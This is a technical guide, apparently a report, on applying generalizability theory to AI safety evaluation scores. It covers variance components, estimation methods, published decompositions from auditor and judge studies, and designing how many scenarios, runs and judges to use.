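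σ²(relative) = σ²<sub>MS</sub>/*n*<sub>s</sub> + σ²<sub>MJ</sub>/*n*<sub>j</sub> + σ²<sub>R</sub>/(*n*<sub>s</sub>*n*<sub>r</sub>) + σ²<sub>MSJ</sub>/(*n*<sub>s</sub>*n*<sub>j</sub>) + σ²<sub>E</sub>/(*n*<sub>s</sub>*n*<sub>r</sub>*n*<sub>j</sub>)

σ²(absolute) = σ²(relative) + σ²<sub>S</sub>/*n*<sub>s</sub> + σ²<sub>J</sub>/*n*<sub>j</sub> + σ²<sub>SJ</sub>/(*n*<sub>s</sub>*n*<sub>j</sub>)

and the coefficients are

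Eρ² = σ²<sub>M</sub> / (σ²<sub>M</sub> + σ²(relative))

Φ = σ²<sub>M</sub> / (σ²<sub>M</sub> + σ²(absolute)).

With 20 scenarios, two runs and two judges, the invented components give a relative error variance of 0.086 and an absolute error variance of 0.229. Eρ² is 0.85 and Φ is 0.69. The square root of an error variance is a standard error in points on the rubric's scale, here 0.29 for relative error and 0.48 for absolute error. With an absolute standard error of 0.48, a developer who sees an average of 2.7 can't be sure that the underlying score is below a limit of 3.0. The largest part of the absolute error variance, 0.10 of the 0.229, comes from having only two judges, who differ in strictness.

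These formulas treat the judges as a random sample. If the panel is fixed, the interaction between the object of measurement and the fixed facet counts as universe-score variance instead of error (Huebner, Skar and Huang, *Mixed Model Generalizability Theory*). Here, σ²<sub>MJ</sub>/*n*<sub>j</sub> = 0.04 is added to the universe-score variance of 0.50, and σ²<sub>J</sub> drops out of absolute error. Eρ² rises to 0.92 and Φ to 0.86, but these values apply only to those two judges.

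The formulas also assume that every target model is tested on the same scenarios. If each model had its own set, σ²<sub>S</sub>/*n*<sub>s</sub> would also count as relative error.

### Ways of estimating the components

The hand calculation used the mean-square method, also known as the method of moments. It extends to the full equation, although the subtractions get longer. The component for target models becomes

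σ²<sub>M</sub> = (MS<sub>M</sub> − MS<sub>MS</sub> − MS<sub>MJ</sub> + MS<sub>MSJ</sub>) / (*n*<sub>s</sub>*n*<sub>r</sub>*n*<sub>j</sub>),

where each MS on the right is the mean square for the source in its subscript. The method doesn't assume that scores follow a bell curve, and anyone can check the arithmetic. Its drawbacks are the negative estimates and the need for a complete, balanced table.

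Restricted maximum likelihood (REML) finds the variances that make the observed scores most probable, correcting for having estimated the averages from the same data. According to *From design of experiments to analysis of variance of multivariate data* (2026), statisticians expect it to be more robust than the mean-square method when data are unbalanced, but it assumes that the effects of scenarios, judges and other sources of variation are roughly normally distributed.

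With balanced data and no negative estimates, REML and mean squares agree. They differ slightly in the hand example because REML estimates cannot go below zero. REML sets the scenario component to zero and treats the scenario differences as noise, so the residual becomes (6 + 16) / (3 + 6) = 2.444, the component for target models becomes 3.389, and the coefficient becomes 0.847 instead of 0.833. The Stanford AIMS Lab notes that the standard likelihood-ratio test of whether a component is zero needs adjustment, because zero is at the edge of the possible range. For a single component, the unadjusted p-value is twice as large as it should be.

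A Bayesian mixed model uses the same equation but adds a prior distribution for each component, which describes the values considered plausible before seeing the data. It produces a posterior distribution, which describes how probable different values are given the data and the prior, rather than a single best estimate. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) calculated its relative and absolute coefficients from every draw of the posterior, which gives an interval for each coefficient without an extra formula. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) switched to a Bayesian model because estimates stuck at zero would have made its results look too certain.

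Bayesian models also do partial pooling. If a target model has only a few runs in one group of scenarios, the Bayesian model pulls its estimate for that group toward the values found in other groups, more strongly when there are fewer runs. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute built a toolkit around this idea, and Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) recommend it in *HiBayES* for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared such models with the cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups of results. On a benchmark of agent tasks, the Bayesian estimates of the benefit from reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the bootstrap estimates. However, the evaluator must choose the priors, and with three or four target models the choice can largely determine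 the estimate of σ²<sub>M</sub>. Publishing results under two or three priors shows how much the choice matters.

### Pass/fail scores

Many safety tests record only whether a response was safe. A logistic mixed model handles such data by putting the sum of effects on the log-odds scale:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = μ + M<sub>m</sub> + S<sub>s</sub> + MS<sub>ms</sub> + …,

where *p* is the probability of a pass. The log-odds scale stretches differences near 0% and 100%. Going from 50% to 54% safe adds 0.16 to the log-odds, while going from 94% to 98% adds 1.14.

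The choice of scale can change how important a source of variance appears. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three judges classify 141 pairs of a prompt and a target model's response, about 94% of which were safe. A linear probability model, which treats pass and fail as 1 and 0, attributed 44% of the variance to judges disagreeing about particular pairs, while a logistic model attributed 87%. The sources ranked the same in both models, but Messing warns that the shares are not intrinsic and don't carry over to data with a different pass rate.

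The linear version is better for estimating the error in a published pass rate because its components are in the same units as that rate. The logistic version suits questions about underlying tendencies, particularly when pass rates are extreme. NIST's *New Report* summarizes Keller and colleagues' use of the logistic version with 22 language models. The models averaged about 83% on two reasoning tasks, but on one they answered the same question more consistently and differed more from question to question than on the other. Logistic mixed models also gave narrower intervals than simple averages, but required more assumptions.

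Sometimes the logistic model cannot be fitted. This can happen when one condition passes every time, because the best estimate of its log-odds is then infinite. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) could not estimate a logistic model for its coding results and used a linear probability model fitted by REML instead. The linear model's error assumptions also failed, so the study treats the resulting p-values only as nominal checks.

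### When most transcripts score 1

On a rubric for serious misconduct, most transcripts from a well-behaved target model get the lowest possible score. This floor effect compresses the differences between target models, so the coefficient can be low even when the judges agree. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) found the corresponding ceiling effect. Its safety dimension had a coefficient of 0.60, the only one below 0.80, because nearly all the models scored close to the maximum, not because the raters disagreed.

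When most scores are at the floor, the comparison between models also depends on very few transcripts. Suppose Model A scores 8 in three of 100 separate scenarios and 1 in the rest, while Model B scores 8 in one and 1 in the rest. Their averages are 1.21 and 1.07. The gap of 0.14 comes from two transcripts, and its standard error is also about 0.14.

Estimates from REML and the usual Bayesian models are also less reliable, because these methods assume normally distributed effects and constant residual variance. In Messing's data, the residual variance ranged from 0.001 for specialized advice to 0.033 for sex crimes, so a single estimate would describe neither category well.

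The AIMS Lab describes a threshold model for ordered scores, in which conduct lies on a continuous hidden scale and each judge has cut-off points between a 1 and a 2, a 2 and a 3, and so on. A judge who rarely gives high scores has high upper cut-offs. The AIMS Lab considers the simpler practice of treating scores as evenly spaced numbers usually defensible when there are five or more categories and the spacing is roughly even. A 10-point rubric on which 90% of scores are 1 has enough categories, but judges rarely use most of them. In that case, reporting the share of transcripts above a chosen score, analyzing it as pass/fail, and then describing how bad the transcripts above that score were is more informative.

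No statistical model can recover differences that the scenarios never brought out. More provocative scenarios can bring them out, but they change the universe of generalization, so the results then apply to conduct under greater provocation.

### Missing scores

The mean-square formulas assume the same number of scores in every cell. If Model A has four runs in the hard scenarios and two in the easy ones, its plain average looks worse than it should, and the sums of squares for different sources overlap. REML and Bayesian models can use the available scores, provided that whether a score is missing doesn't depend on what it would have been.

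Missing cells are especially harmful when there are few target models. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks, but Gemini 2.5 Pro had answered the sycophancy questions in place of Gemini 3 Pro. Because of that one invalid cell out of 24, the study dropped Gemini from its generalizability analysis, leaving five models.

### Small numbers of target models

An evaluation may have thousands of scores but only five target models. Extra scenarios and runs make each target model's average more precise, but the variance between target models is still estimated from five values. *Uniform inference in linear mixed models* (2025) makes this point mathematically: with crossed facets, the effective number of observations falls from the total number of scores to the size of the smallest facet.

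The uncertainty is large even in the ideal case where the evaluator knows every universe score exactly. If universe scores are normally distributed across the population of target models, the 95% interval for their variance is as follows:

| Target models | Lower limit, as a multiple of the estimate | Upper limit, as a multiple of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.27 | 39.5 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 8.3 |
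| 10 | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 0.58 | 2.1 |
| 40 | 0.67 | 1.6 |

For a complete one-facet table, the evaluator can calculate an interval for Eρ² from the ratio of two mean squares, *F* = 16 / 2.667 = 6.0 in the hand example. The estimate itself equals 1 − 1/*F* = 0.833. The limits use the F distribution with 2 and 6 degrees of freedom, whose upper and lower 2.5% points are 7.26 and 0.0254:

lower limit = 1 − 7.26 / 6.0 = −0.21, which becomes 0

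upper limit = 1 − 0.0254 / 6.0 = 0.996.

So the 0.833, although high, is compatible with almost any reliability. Real studies can be nearly as uncertain. *Safety Under Scaffolding* estimated a coefficient of 0.251 from its five remaining models, with an interval from 0.000 to 0.879.

To get that interval, a program repeatedly drew five models at random from the five, allowing repeats, and recalculated the coefficient each time. This resampling works for complicated designs but is unreliable with very few target models. With three, one draw in nine contains the same model three times and so shows no differences between models. Formula-based standard errors have problems too. *Asymptotic Theory for Restricted Maximum Likelihood Estimators in Generalized Linear Mixed Models* (2026) found that some are too small in small samples because they rely on estimated effects that the fitting procedure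 has already pulled toward zero. For designs with several facets, a Bayesian posterior is usually the most practical way to get an interval.

Another useful check is to re-estimate the components with each target model removed in turn, as *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) did. In the hand example, the component for target models is 0.92 without Model A, 7.42 without Model B and 1.67 without Model C. The corresponding coefficients are 0.46, 0.93 and 0.83. A result that depends this much on which models were included is weak evidence of how well the test would separate others.

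*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) advises treating results as essentially descriptive when there are fewer than five independent models. Independence matters because two models fine-tuned from the same base model are likely to share many tendencies and add less information than two unrelated ones. With fewer than five, the evaluator can still report standard errors in score points. These don't use σ²<sub>M</sub>, and the scenario and run components they do use are often estimated from far more data.

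### Software

The R package lme4 fits the full equation by REML. With one row per score and a unique label for each transcript, the formula is

```
lmer(score ~ 1 + (1|model) + (1|scenario) + (1|judge)
     + (1|model:scenario) + (1|model:judge) + (1|scenario:judge)
     + (1|transcript) + (1|model:scenario:judge), data = scores)
```

Each term in brackets specifies one variance component, and the program adds the residual automatically. The transcript label identifies the run. If the runs are numbered 1, 2, 3 within each scenario, using `(1|run)` instead would be a mistake because the program would treat every first run as the same condition. If judges score each transcript more than once, `(1|transcript:judge)` separates lasting disagreement about a transcript from inconsistency between repeated calls to the same judge. For pass/fail scores, `glmer` takes the same formula with `family =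 binomial`. For Bayesian models, brms accepts nearly the same notation, and the HiBayES toolkit is available for Python.

Some packages written for AI evaluation need care. In R, aiEvalR's *The Generalizability-Theory Core* treats the test case as the object of measurement and the AI model as a facet. An evaluator comparing target models has to swap those roles, or the coefficient will measure how well the test distinguishes cases. The Python function in AIMS Foundations' *Source code for torch_measure.metrics.generalizability* (2026) uses mean squares and includes the resampling method for intervals. It handles target models, scenarios and repeats but not judges, and it rejects tables with empty cells.

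The 12 scores from the hand calculation can serve as a quick test of any program. A REML fit with terms for target model and scenario should give 3.389 for target models, 0 for scenarios and 2.444 for the residual, usually with a warning that one component is at its boundary. The Python function should give 3.333 for target models and 0 for scenarios. It lists all of the 2.667 as interaction, returns 0 for the residual, and separately flags the residual as not identifiable. A user who misses the flag could conclude that the target models behave identically on every run, even though the data contain no repeated runs.

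## Where the variance lies in published safety scores

Researchers have published few variance decompositions of safety scores, and the main ones each cover only some sources of error. None of the four data sets below varies target models, scenarios, runs, auditors and judges at once.

| Data | Target models | Scenarios | Runs per scenario | Auditors | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety benchmarks under four configurations | 6 | 2,617 questions from 4 benchmarks | 1 | none | 1, for a fifth of the answers |
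| Norwegian audits | 6 | 8, held fixed | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| AILuminate sample | 4, pooled | 36 prompts | 1 | none | 3 |
| MindEval therapy sessions | 5 | 50 | 5 | 1 simulated patient | 5 |

The percentages in these studies are also shares of different totals. Some are shares of the variance in single scores, some are shares of the variance in an average, and others compare one factor only with the residual variance. An evaluator has to check which total each percentage uses before comparing it with figures from a new study.

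### Benchmarks and scenarios

The largest data set comes from David Gringras's *Safety Under Scaffolding* and contains 60,112 answers, each scored as safe or unsafe. Six models answered questions from four benchmarks, which covered social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy, and whether a model refuses harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones. Each model answered directly and inside three scaffolds, which are programs that control how a model works through a task. One scaffold offered simple tools, another added a critic, and the third, called map-reduce, split each question into parts and combined the answers.

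| Source | Share of variation in single outcomes |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | 15.1% |
| Model × benchmark | 1.9% |
| Model | 1.5% |
| Scaffold × benchmark | 1.5% |
| Model × scaffold | 0.5% |
| Scaffold | 0.5% |
| Leftover variation within cells | 77.6% |

The shares don't add up to exactly 100% because some cells are empty. The benchmark's 15.1% share reflects how much the safe rate differs between benchmarks, from 90.8% on bias to 33.8% on sycophancy when models answered directly. This difference cancels out when models are compared on the same benchmarks, so it is little evidence of how well the test ranks them.

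An effect that matters in practice can account for a tiny share of the variance in pass/fail data. Scaffolds explain only 0.5% of the variance, but map-reduce lowered the overall safe rate by 7.3 percentage points, or one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions. The safe rates for the four configurations were 75.9%, 75.1%, 75.0% and 68.6%. As proportions, these have a variance of about 0.0009, which is about 0.5% of the variance of single safe-or-unsafe outcomes with an average safe rate of 74% (0.74 × 0.26, or 0.19). Averaging across models also hides effects in opposite directions. On sycophancy, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safe rate by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, while the pooled rate rose by only 0.4.

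Question format also affects scores, but the table doesn't include it because each benchmark kept one format. In a separate experiment, Gringras gave five models the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. The share of answers that resisted sycophancy was 33.7% for multiple-choice questions and 53.3% for open-ended ones, and the top model changed from GPT-5.2 to Opus 4.6. Some of this gap may come from the scoring, since a program extracted the multiple-choice answers and a judge read the open-ended ones.

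Gringras also estimated how reliably an average over all the benchmarks and scaffolds would rank models, using the safe rate in each cell for the five models with complete data. The interaction between model and benchmark accounts for 58.8% of the random variance in this analysis, compared with 1.9% of the variation in single outcomes. The share is much larger because averaging hundreds of answers removes most of the leftover noise, and because the total evidently leaves out differences in the benchmarks' overall difficulty. GPT-5.2 illustrates the interaction. When answering directly, it was second-best of five models at resisting sycophancy but refused 57.1% of the harmless requests, compared with 30.9% for all six models together.

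The resulting generalizability coefficient is 0.251. The models' universe scores have an estimated standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points, and the coefficient implies a relative standard error of about 4.5 points, so the typical error is larger than the typical difference between models.

But the interval of 0.000 to 0.879 covers both a useless average and a very good one, so it doesn't show that the average is unreliable. The coefficient was above 0.70 in 18.4% of the resamples. Leaving out the sycophancy benchmark raises the estimate to 0.58, using all six models with REML gives 0.37, and using the data before exclusions gives 0.00. The intervals for all these estimates include zero.

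The interval also gives no reason to doubt the separate benchmark scores. Opus 4.6 resisted sycophancy in 49.0% of 500 questions and Llama 4 in 11.0%, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

Gringras concludes that a single composite safety score is not a defensible basis for deciding whether to deploy a model. The interval alone shows only that five models are too few to tell whether the composite is reliable. The interaction supports the conclusion better, because a company worried about sycophancy could be badly misled by GPT-5.2's or Llama 4's average, even if that average were reliable.

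However, bias and sycophancy are different constructs, so these benchmarks resemble the dimensions of a rubric more than its scenarios. Some of the interaction reflects real differences between the models' profiles and would remain however many questions each benchmark had. The interaction doesn't show how much a score on one dimension depends on the choice of scenarios.

Gautam and colleagues tested seven models from the Qwen and Gemma families on four Norwegian and three English scenario packs, with ten runs each and one judge. The ranking of two of these models depended on the language. Gemma 3 12B averaged higher than Qwen3.5 4B on the Norwegian packs (38 versus 23 out of 100) but lower on the English ones (24 versus 68).

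They didn't calculate variance components for this comparison, but the averages and standard deviations they published are enough for the mean-square method. In squared points, the results are:

| Source | All seven packs | Norwegian packs only |
|---|---|---|
| Target model | 385 | 243 |
| Pack | 29 | 48 |
| Target model × pack | 233 | 24 |
| Chance in a single run | 113 | 95 |

Across all seven packs, the interaction is eight times as large as the difference in the packs' general difficulty. Even with unlimited reruns, the coefficient for a score from one pack would be only 385 / (385 + 233), or 0.62. With the Norwegian packs alone, it would be 243 / (243 + 24), or 0.91. Most of the interaction comes from Qwen models doing better in English and Gemma models doing better in Norwegian. The 0.91 figure is reasonable for an agency whose users all write Norwegian, but not for a developer making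 a claim about the models' safety in general.

These estimates understate the interaction for single scenarios, because each pack averages several. The judge was a version of Qwen3.5 35B, one of the seven target models, so any bias toward its own family would count as a difference between target models.

### The auditor

The main experiment by Gautam and colleagues held the scenarios fixed and varied the auditor and judge. The target models were three sizes of Qwen3.5, each in its normal form and with its tendency to refuse removed. Four sizes of Qwen3.5 served as auditors and judges, and none was paired with a target larger than itself. Partial eta squared was 0.52 for the target model, 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge.

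These values add up to 1.05, which would be impossible if they were shares of one total. Partial η² compares each factor with the residual alone:

partial η² = SS<sub>factor</sub> / (SS<sub>factor</sub> + SS<sub>residual</sub>),

where SS is a sum of squares. The other factors don't appear in the denominator. Setting the residual sum of squares to 1 and solving for the others gives approximate shares of a common total:

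| Source | Partial η² | Sum of squares relative to residual | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | 0.518 | 1.07 | 38% |
| Auditor | 0.284 | 0.40 | 14% |
| Judge | 0.246 | 0.33 | 12% |
| Residual | | 1.00 | 36% |

The difference between partial η² and share of the common total matters when comparing analyses. With only the safety-trained target models, the judge's partial η² rises from 0.25 to 0.69, but its share of the common total rises only from 12% to 18%. Partial η² rises so much mainly because the residual is much smaller relative to everything else.

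Even the converted shares aren't variance components, because they depend on which auditors and judges the researchers included and still contain noise. The statistical model also has no interaction terms, so an auditor's extra harshness toward one target model goes into the residual, together with chance. That extra harshness distorts comparisons between target models, whereas equal harshness toward all of them increases the auditor's share without changing the rankings.

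The gaps between safety-trained models nearly disappeared when GPT-5, a very strong auditor, tested them, which is evidence that auditors do disturb comparisons. Including GPT-5 as both auditor and judge raised the auditor's partial η² to 0.39 and lowered the judge's to 0.18. An auditor that is too weak causes the opposite problem because it doesn't push models hard enough to bring out bad conduct.

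Exams also separate candidates best when the questions are neither too easy nor too hard for them. The Stanford AIMS Lab derives this result for benchmarks. Once the leading models answer nearly every question correctly, each further question adds almost no information about which is better, even if the benchmark's overall reliability looks high.

Gautam and colleagues therefore recommend an auditor whose capability matches that of the target models, which is sensible for ranking them. But a developer who needs to know how well a model resists a determined attacker still needs the strong auditor, even though all the candidates may do badly against it.

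The auditor's instructions can matter as well as its capability. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that the context an automated auditor receives can affect the conduct it brings out. Auditors can also refuse to take part. In two pairings that used GPT-5.6 to test for compliance with harmful requests, the auditor's refusals meant that only one of the study's conditions had transcripts, so the researchers excluded both pairings from their main statistical models. Missing data of this kind reflects the auditor's safety training rather than the target model's conduct.

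### Judges

How much the judge matters depends on the dimension. Gautam and colleagues ran Petri with the same families of target models, auditors and judges. For "concerning", the target model had the largest partial η² in every analysis, and neither the auditor's nor the judge's exceeded 0.16. For "admirable", partial η² was 0.255 (95% interval 0.18 to 0.33) for the judge, 0.201 (0.13 to 0.29) for the target model and near zero for the auditor. The judge and target model intervals overlap, so it isn't clear which effect is larger, but changing the judge could move an "admirable" score about as much as changing the target model.

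A dimension may still not be useful for safety even if the target model explains a large share of the variance in its scores. The partial η² of the target model was about 0.5 for unprompted bizarre behavior, but that dimension did not reliably separate the safety-trained models from their altered versions. Scores on other dimensions hardly varied because the behavior they measure almost never occurred.

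Messing found a much larger role for judges. The 141 responses in that study came from four target models answering 36 prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, which funded the work. Besides using three judges, Messing varied the wording of their instructions, their temperature, and the number of repeated calls. The shares below refer to the variance of the average safe rate:

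| Source | Share |
|---|---|
| Judge | 43.8% |
| Differences between responses in the same hazard category | 20.8% |
| Judge × response | 16.7% |
| Judge × wording of the instructions | 12.4% |
| Any other source | below 5% each |

The wording of the instructions contributed less than 0.5% of the variance on average, and the effect of temperature was also negligible. But a change of wording made some judges stricter and others more lenient, which accounted for 12.4%. The three sources involving judges account for 73% of the variance, and for 68% to 83% if any one judge is left out.

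The judges' general strictness is so prominent here because the scores are averaged. In single scores, the largest part of the variance came from judges disagreeing about particular responses. Averaging over 141 responses partly cancels these disagreements, but it doesn't reduce differences in strictness, since a lenient judge is lenient throughout.

The result applies to the absolute safe rate, and Messing did not estimate whether judges favored particular target models. The 43.8% is a good reason to distrust a rule such as "release the model if 95% of its answers are safe" when only one judge did the scoring, but it isn't evidence that the ranking is wrong. AILuminate has used a single fixed evaluator since version 1.2, which keeps its scores consistent but makes that evaluator's strictness part of every score.

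The MindEval results from Zhu and colleagues make it possible to separate the two effects. MindEval simulates ten-turn therapy sessions and scores the target model from 1 to 5 on a mixture of empathy, safety and clinical appropriateness. Averaged over the five target models, the variance components are:

| Source | Variance |
|---|---|
| Scenario | 0.018 |
| Run | 0.037 |
| Judge | 0.248 |
| Residual | 0.120 |

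Because Zhu and colleagues fitted each target model separately, the judge component combines how strict judges are in general with how differently they treat particular target models. Splitting their published averages for each judge and target model shows that general strictness makes up 54% of the component. The other 46%, or about 0.114, comes from judges treating target models differently, and it remains when target models are compared. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge put itself 1.45 points ahead of GPT-5.2, while Qwen 2.5 7B put GPT-5.2 ahead by 0.18.

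### Runs and repeated judging

Gautam and colleagues also measured how quickly scores stabilize as the number of runs grows. For safety-trained target models, a scenario's score from a single run was typically 8.3 points from the ten-run average. With nine runs, the difference was 0.9 points, and they concluded that ten runs make scores stable to within roughly one point.

That conclusion is too optimistic. The ten-run average includes the nine runs, so the two figures are bound to be close. The error relative to the long-run average falls much more slowly. If the runs are independent, an average of nine has a third of the error of a single run, so it would typically be just under 3 points from the long-run average. Averaging over several scenarios reduces this error further.

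In the comparison of Norwegian models, the overall scores of the largest Borealis and Gemma models on the full 36-scenario test each varied from run to run with a standard deviation of about 5 points. With ten runs per model, the standard error of the difference between their mean scores is about 2.2 points. The observed difference is 6.0 points, so run-to-run variation is unlikely to explain Borealis's lead.

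Published results seem to conflict on how much scores change when the same output is scored again. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a study of judges outside safety, two small OpenAI models scored answers to 29 questions 50 times. Inconsistency between calls to the same judge accounted for 44.7% of the variance in the scores. But *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), which tests safety in conversations that include images, scored the same outputs three times and found that the target models' average scores changed very little compared with the differences between models.

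The two findings are compatible because one concerns single scores and the other concerns averages over many. In Messing's data, the inconsistency of repeated calls also made up a large part of the variance in single scores but contributed less than 0.5% to the variance of the average. This inconsistency therefore matters when a judge is used to decide whether to escalate one conversation, but repeated calls to the same judge would help little when comparing averages over hundreds of transcripts.

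### The comparison with performance assessment

In essays and practical tests, candidates' uneven performance across tasks causes more error than disagreement between markers. The usual reference for this classic finding is a 1993 paper by Richard Shavelson, Gail Baxter and Xiaohong Gao. The human-scored stories in Song and colleagues' Mandarin test fit this pattern. If safety scores behaved the same way, evaluators should generally pay for more scenarios before adding judges.

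The parallel holds when the scenarios differ greatly. Across the Norwegian and English packs, the interaction between target model and pack was far larger than the chance variance remaining after ten runs. But that comparison used only one judge, so it can't show whether scenarios mattered more than the choice of judge would have.

MindEval has both facets, and its results reverse the classic finding. Its scenario component is 0.018, while the component from judges treating target models differently is 0.114. Even if the whole scenario component came from target models handling particular scenarios unusually well or badly, it would be less than a sixth of the judge component. Zhu and colleagues point out that MindEval applies the same rubric to different patient profiles, so its scenarios vary much less in difficulty than general questions do. A rubric tested on many versions of one situation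 may well show the same pattern.

The judges also differ from exam markers in their training. Song and colleagues' human raters were trained for the task, whereas the MindEval judges were general-purpose models from five developers, including one small, older model. Training partly explains why rater error in exams is small, so evaluators shouldn't expect similarly small error from judges they have not calibrated.

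Audits can repeat a task, which helps separate the interaction from chance. Across the seven packs, a study with only one run would have combined the two into a single figure of about 346, of which 113 was chance. Treating all of it as lasting weak spots would have overstated them by nearly half.

Lasting weak spots can also have different causes in language models. For example, the Stanford AIMS Lab notes that a model may have memorized a particular question, or a question may happen to be easy for one family of models. If a published safety scenario was in a target model's training data, the model's good behavior on it may not carry over even to a close variant.

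Petri's auditor has no real equivalent in a written exam, where every candidate reads the same question. It is closest to an actor playing a patient in a medical exam, but the actor has a script and the auditor doesn't. A scenario that seems to expose a weak spot in one target model may do so only because of how a particular auditor pursues it. Testing this would require crossing several auditors with several scenarios and target models and repeating each combination, which none of these studies did.

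## Choosing how many scenarios, runs and judges to use

A D study uses variance components estimated from existing data to predict the reliability of untried designs. The data might come from a pilot in which a few target models each went through a dozen scenarios several times, with two or three judges. The evaluator can then work out, before paying for the full test, whether to spend the money on more scenarios, runs or judges.

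### A worked D study

The components below are invented and assume scores from 1 to 10. Averaging divides each error component by the number of conditions averaged over, shown in the last column.

| Component | Value | Divisor |
|---|---|---|
| Target model | 1.00 | none |
| Target model × scenario | 1.50 | scenarios |
| Run | 1.00 | scenarios × runs |
| Target model × judge | 0.25 | judges |
| Target model × scenario × judge | 0.20 | scenarios × judges |
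| Residual | 0.30 | scenarios × runs × judges |

With 20 scenarios, one run of each and one judge, the relative error variance is

1.50/20 + 1.00/20 + 0.25/1 + 0.20/20 + 0.30/20 = 0.40,

and Eρ² is 1.00 / 1.40, or 0.714. The same arithmetic gives the coefficient for any other design:

| Scenarios | Runs of each | Judges | Conversations per target model | Transcript readings by judges | Eρ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
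| 20 | 1 | 1 | 20 | 20 | 0.714 |
| 20 | 5 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.742 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.781 |
| 20 | 1 | 3 | 20 | 60 | 0.822 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 | 100 | 300 | 0.901 |

With 20 scenarios and one judge, the scenario component contributes 1.50/20 = 0.075 to the error and the judge component contributes its full 0.25. Adding two judges therefore helps more than adding 80 conversations, even though the judge component is only a sixth of the scenario component.

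For a fixed number of conversations, new scenarios are always at least as good as repeated runs, because they reduce the run error equally and the target model × scenario error as well. Repeats become worthwhile when a good scenario costs much more to write than to run. The number of runs per scenario that gives the least error for a given budget is

*n*<sub>r</sub> = √[ (σ²<sub>R</sub> + σ²<sub>E</sub>/*n*<sub>j</sub>) / (σ²<sub>MS</sub> + σ²<sub>MSJ</sub>/*n*<sub>j</sub>) × *c* ],

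where *c* is the cost of writing a scenario divided by the cost of running and scoring it once with every target model. If writing costs ten times as much, one judge and the components above give √(1.30 / 1.70 × 10) = 2.8, so about three runs.

Some published advice recommends more runs than this because it concerns a different claim. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at a fixed set of software-repair tasks and found that a model's single-run score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run the researchers picked. If the claim covers only those tasks, repeating them is the only way to reduce the error. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) recommends at least three responses per prompt. One response from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority verdict of 20 responses for 92.5% of prompts, and three matched it for 95%. The improvement matters when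 each prompt needs the right label. In an average over hundreds of prompts, many of the wrong labels cancel, and 60 prompts tried once give a more precise average than 20 tried three times.

Adding judges also reduces error only up to a point. *Generalizability Theory* (Verhelst, 2004), a guide for language examiners, gives the example of young musicians playing before a jury. If a musician plays one piece badly, every jury member hears the same bad performance, so a larger jury would not correct for it. The same is true of judges who all read the same transcript. Even with unlimited judges, running 20 scenarios once each would leave an error variance of 1.50/20 + 1.00/20 = 0.125, for a coefficient of 0.889.

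Using Australian data from PISA, the international school test, Verhelst shows that agreement between raters of the same answers can be misleading. With ten reading questions and one rater per answer, two independent ratings of the same answers should correlate at 0.972. If the pupils took the test twice, the correlation would be about 0.793, assuming that pupils have no lasting strengths on particular questions. According to Verhelst, PISA's technical report for 2000 wrongly presents the first kind of correlation as the second. A safety evaluator could easily make the same mistake when a second judge rescores old transcripts and largely agrees with the first.

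### The one-judge ceiling

With a single judge, the relative error variance is

σ²<sub>MJ</sub> + (σ²<sub>MS</sub> + σ²<sub>MSJ</sub> + σ²<sub>R</sub>/*n*<sub>r</sub> + σ²<sub>E</sub>/*n*<sub>r</sub>) / *n*<sub>s</sub>.

As the number of scenarios grows, everything in brackets shrinks toward zero and σ²<sub>MJ</sub> stays. The coefficient therefore approaches

σ²<sub>M</sub> / (σ²<sub>M</sub> + σ²<sub>MJ</sub>) = 1.00 / 1.25 = 0.80

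and never gets there. If a judge is easier on Model A's style of answer than other judges are, it is easier in every scenario, and a thousand scenarios will reproduce the favoritism very precisely.

The number of scenarios needed rises steeply as the coefficient approaches the ceiling. With the invented components and one run per scenario, a coefficient of 0.75 requires 36 scenarios, 0.78 requires 94, 0.79 requires 190 and 0.799 requires 1,918. Adding a second judge raises the ceiling to 1.00 / (1.00 + 0.25/2), or 0.889, and a third raises it to 0.923.

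The second judge has to be a different model, because rerunning the first one averages out its inconsistency but not its bias toward particular systems. In Anand's panel, reaching the same judge through another provider produced only 1.4% to 5.0% as much disagreement about systems as changing the model did. Anand also checked whether averaging *k* judges divides this component of the disagreement by *k*. Across many random groups of two and three judges, the observed value was between 0.93 and 1.11 times the predicted one.

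The ceiling doesn't apply if the claim covers only one named judge. That judge's favoritism then counts as universe-score variance, as with any fixed facet, and the coefficient for the original 20 scenarios becomes 1.25 / 1.40, or 0.893.

A pilot may also give a very imprecise estimate of the ceiling. With five target models and three judges, an estimate of 0.25 for σ²<sub>MJ</sub> would have a 95% interval from 0.11 to 0.92, even if the pilot measured every judge's average for every target model exactly. With σ²<sub>M</sub> held at 1.00, the ceiling could be anywhere from 0.52 to 0.90. An evaluator should run the D study with both a low and a high value of σ²<sub>MJ</sub> before deciding that one judge is enough.

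### The minimum detectable difference

A coefficient doesn't tell a reader whether a gap of half a point between two target models means anything. The minimum detectable difference does:

MDD = 1.96 × √(2 × relative error variance).

The formula includes the 2 because both target models' averages contain error, and 1.96 corresponds to the usual 95% level. For the original design, the MDD is 1.96 × √0.80, or 1.75 points. Using 100 scenarios lowers it to 1.47, using three judges lowers it to 1.29, and doing both lowers it to 0.92.

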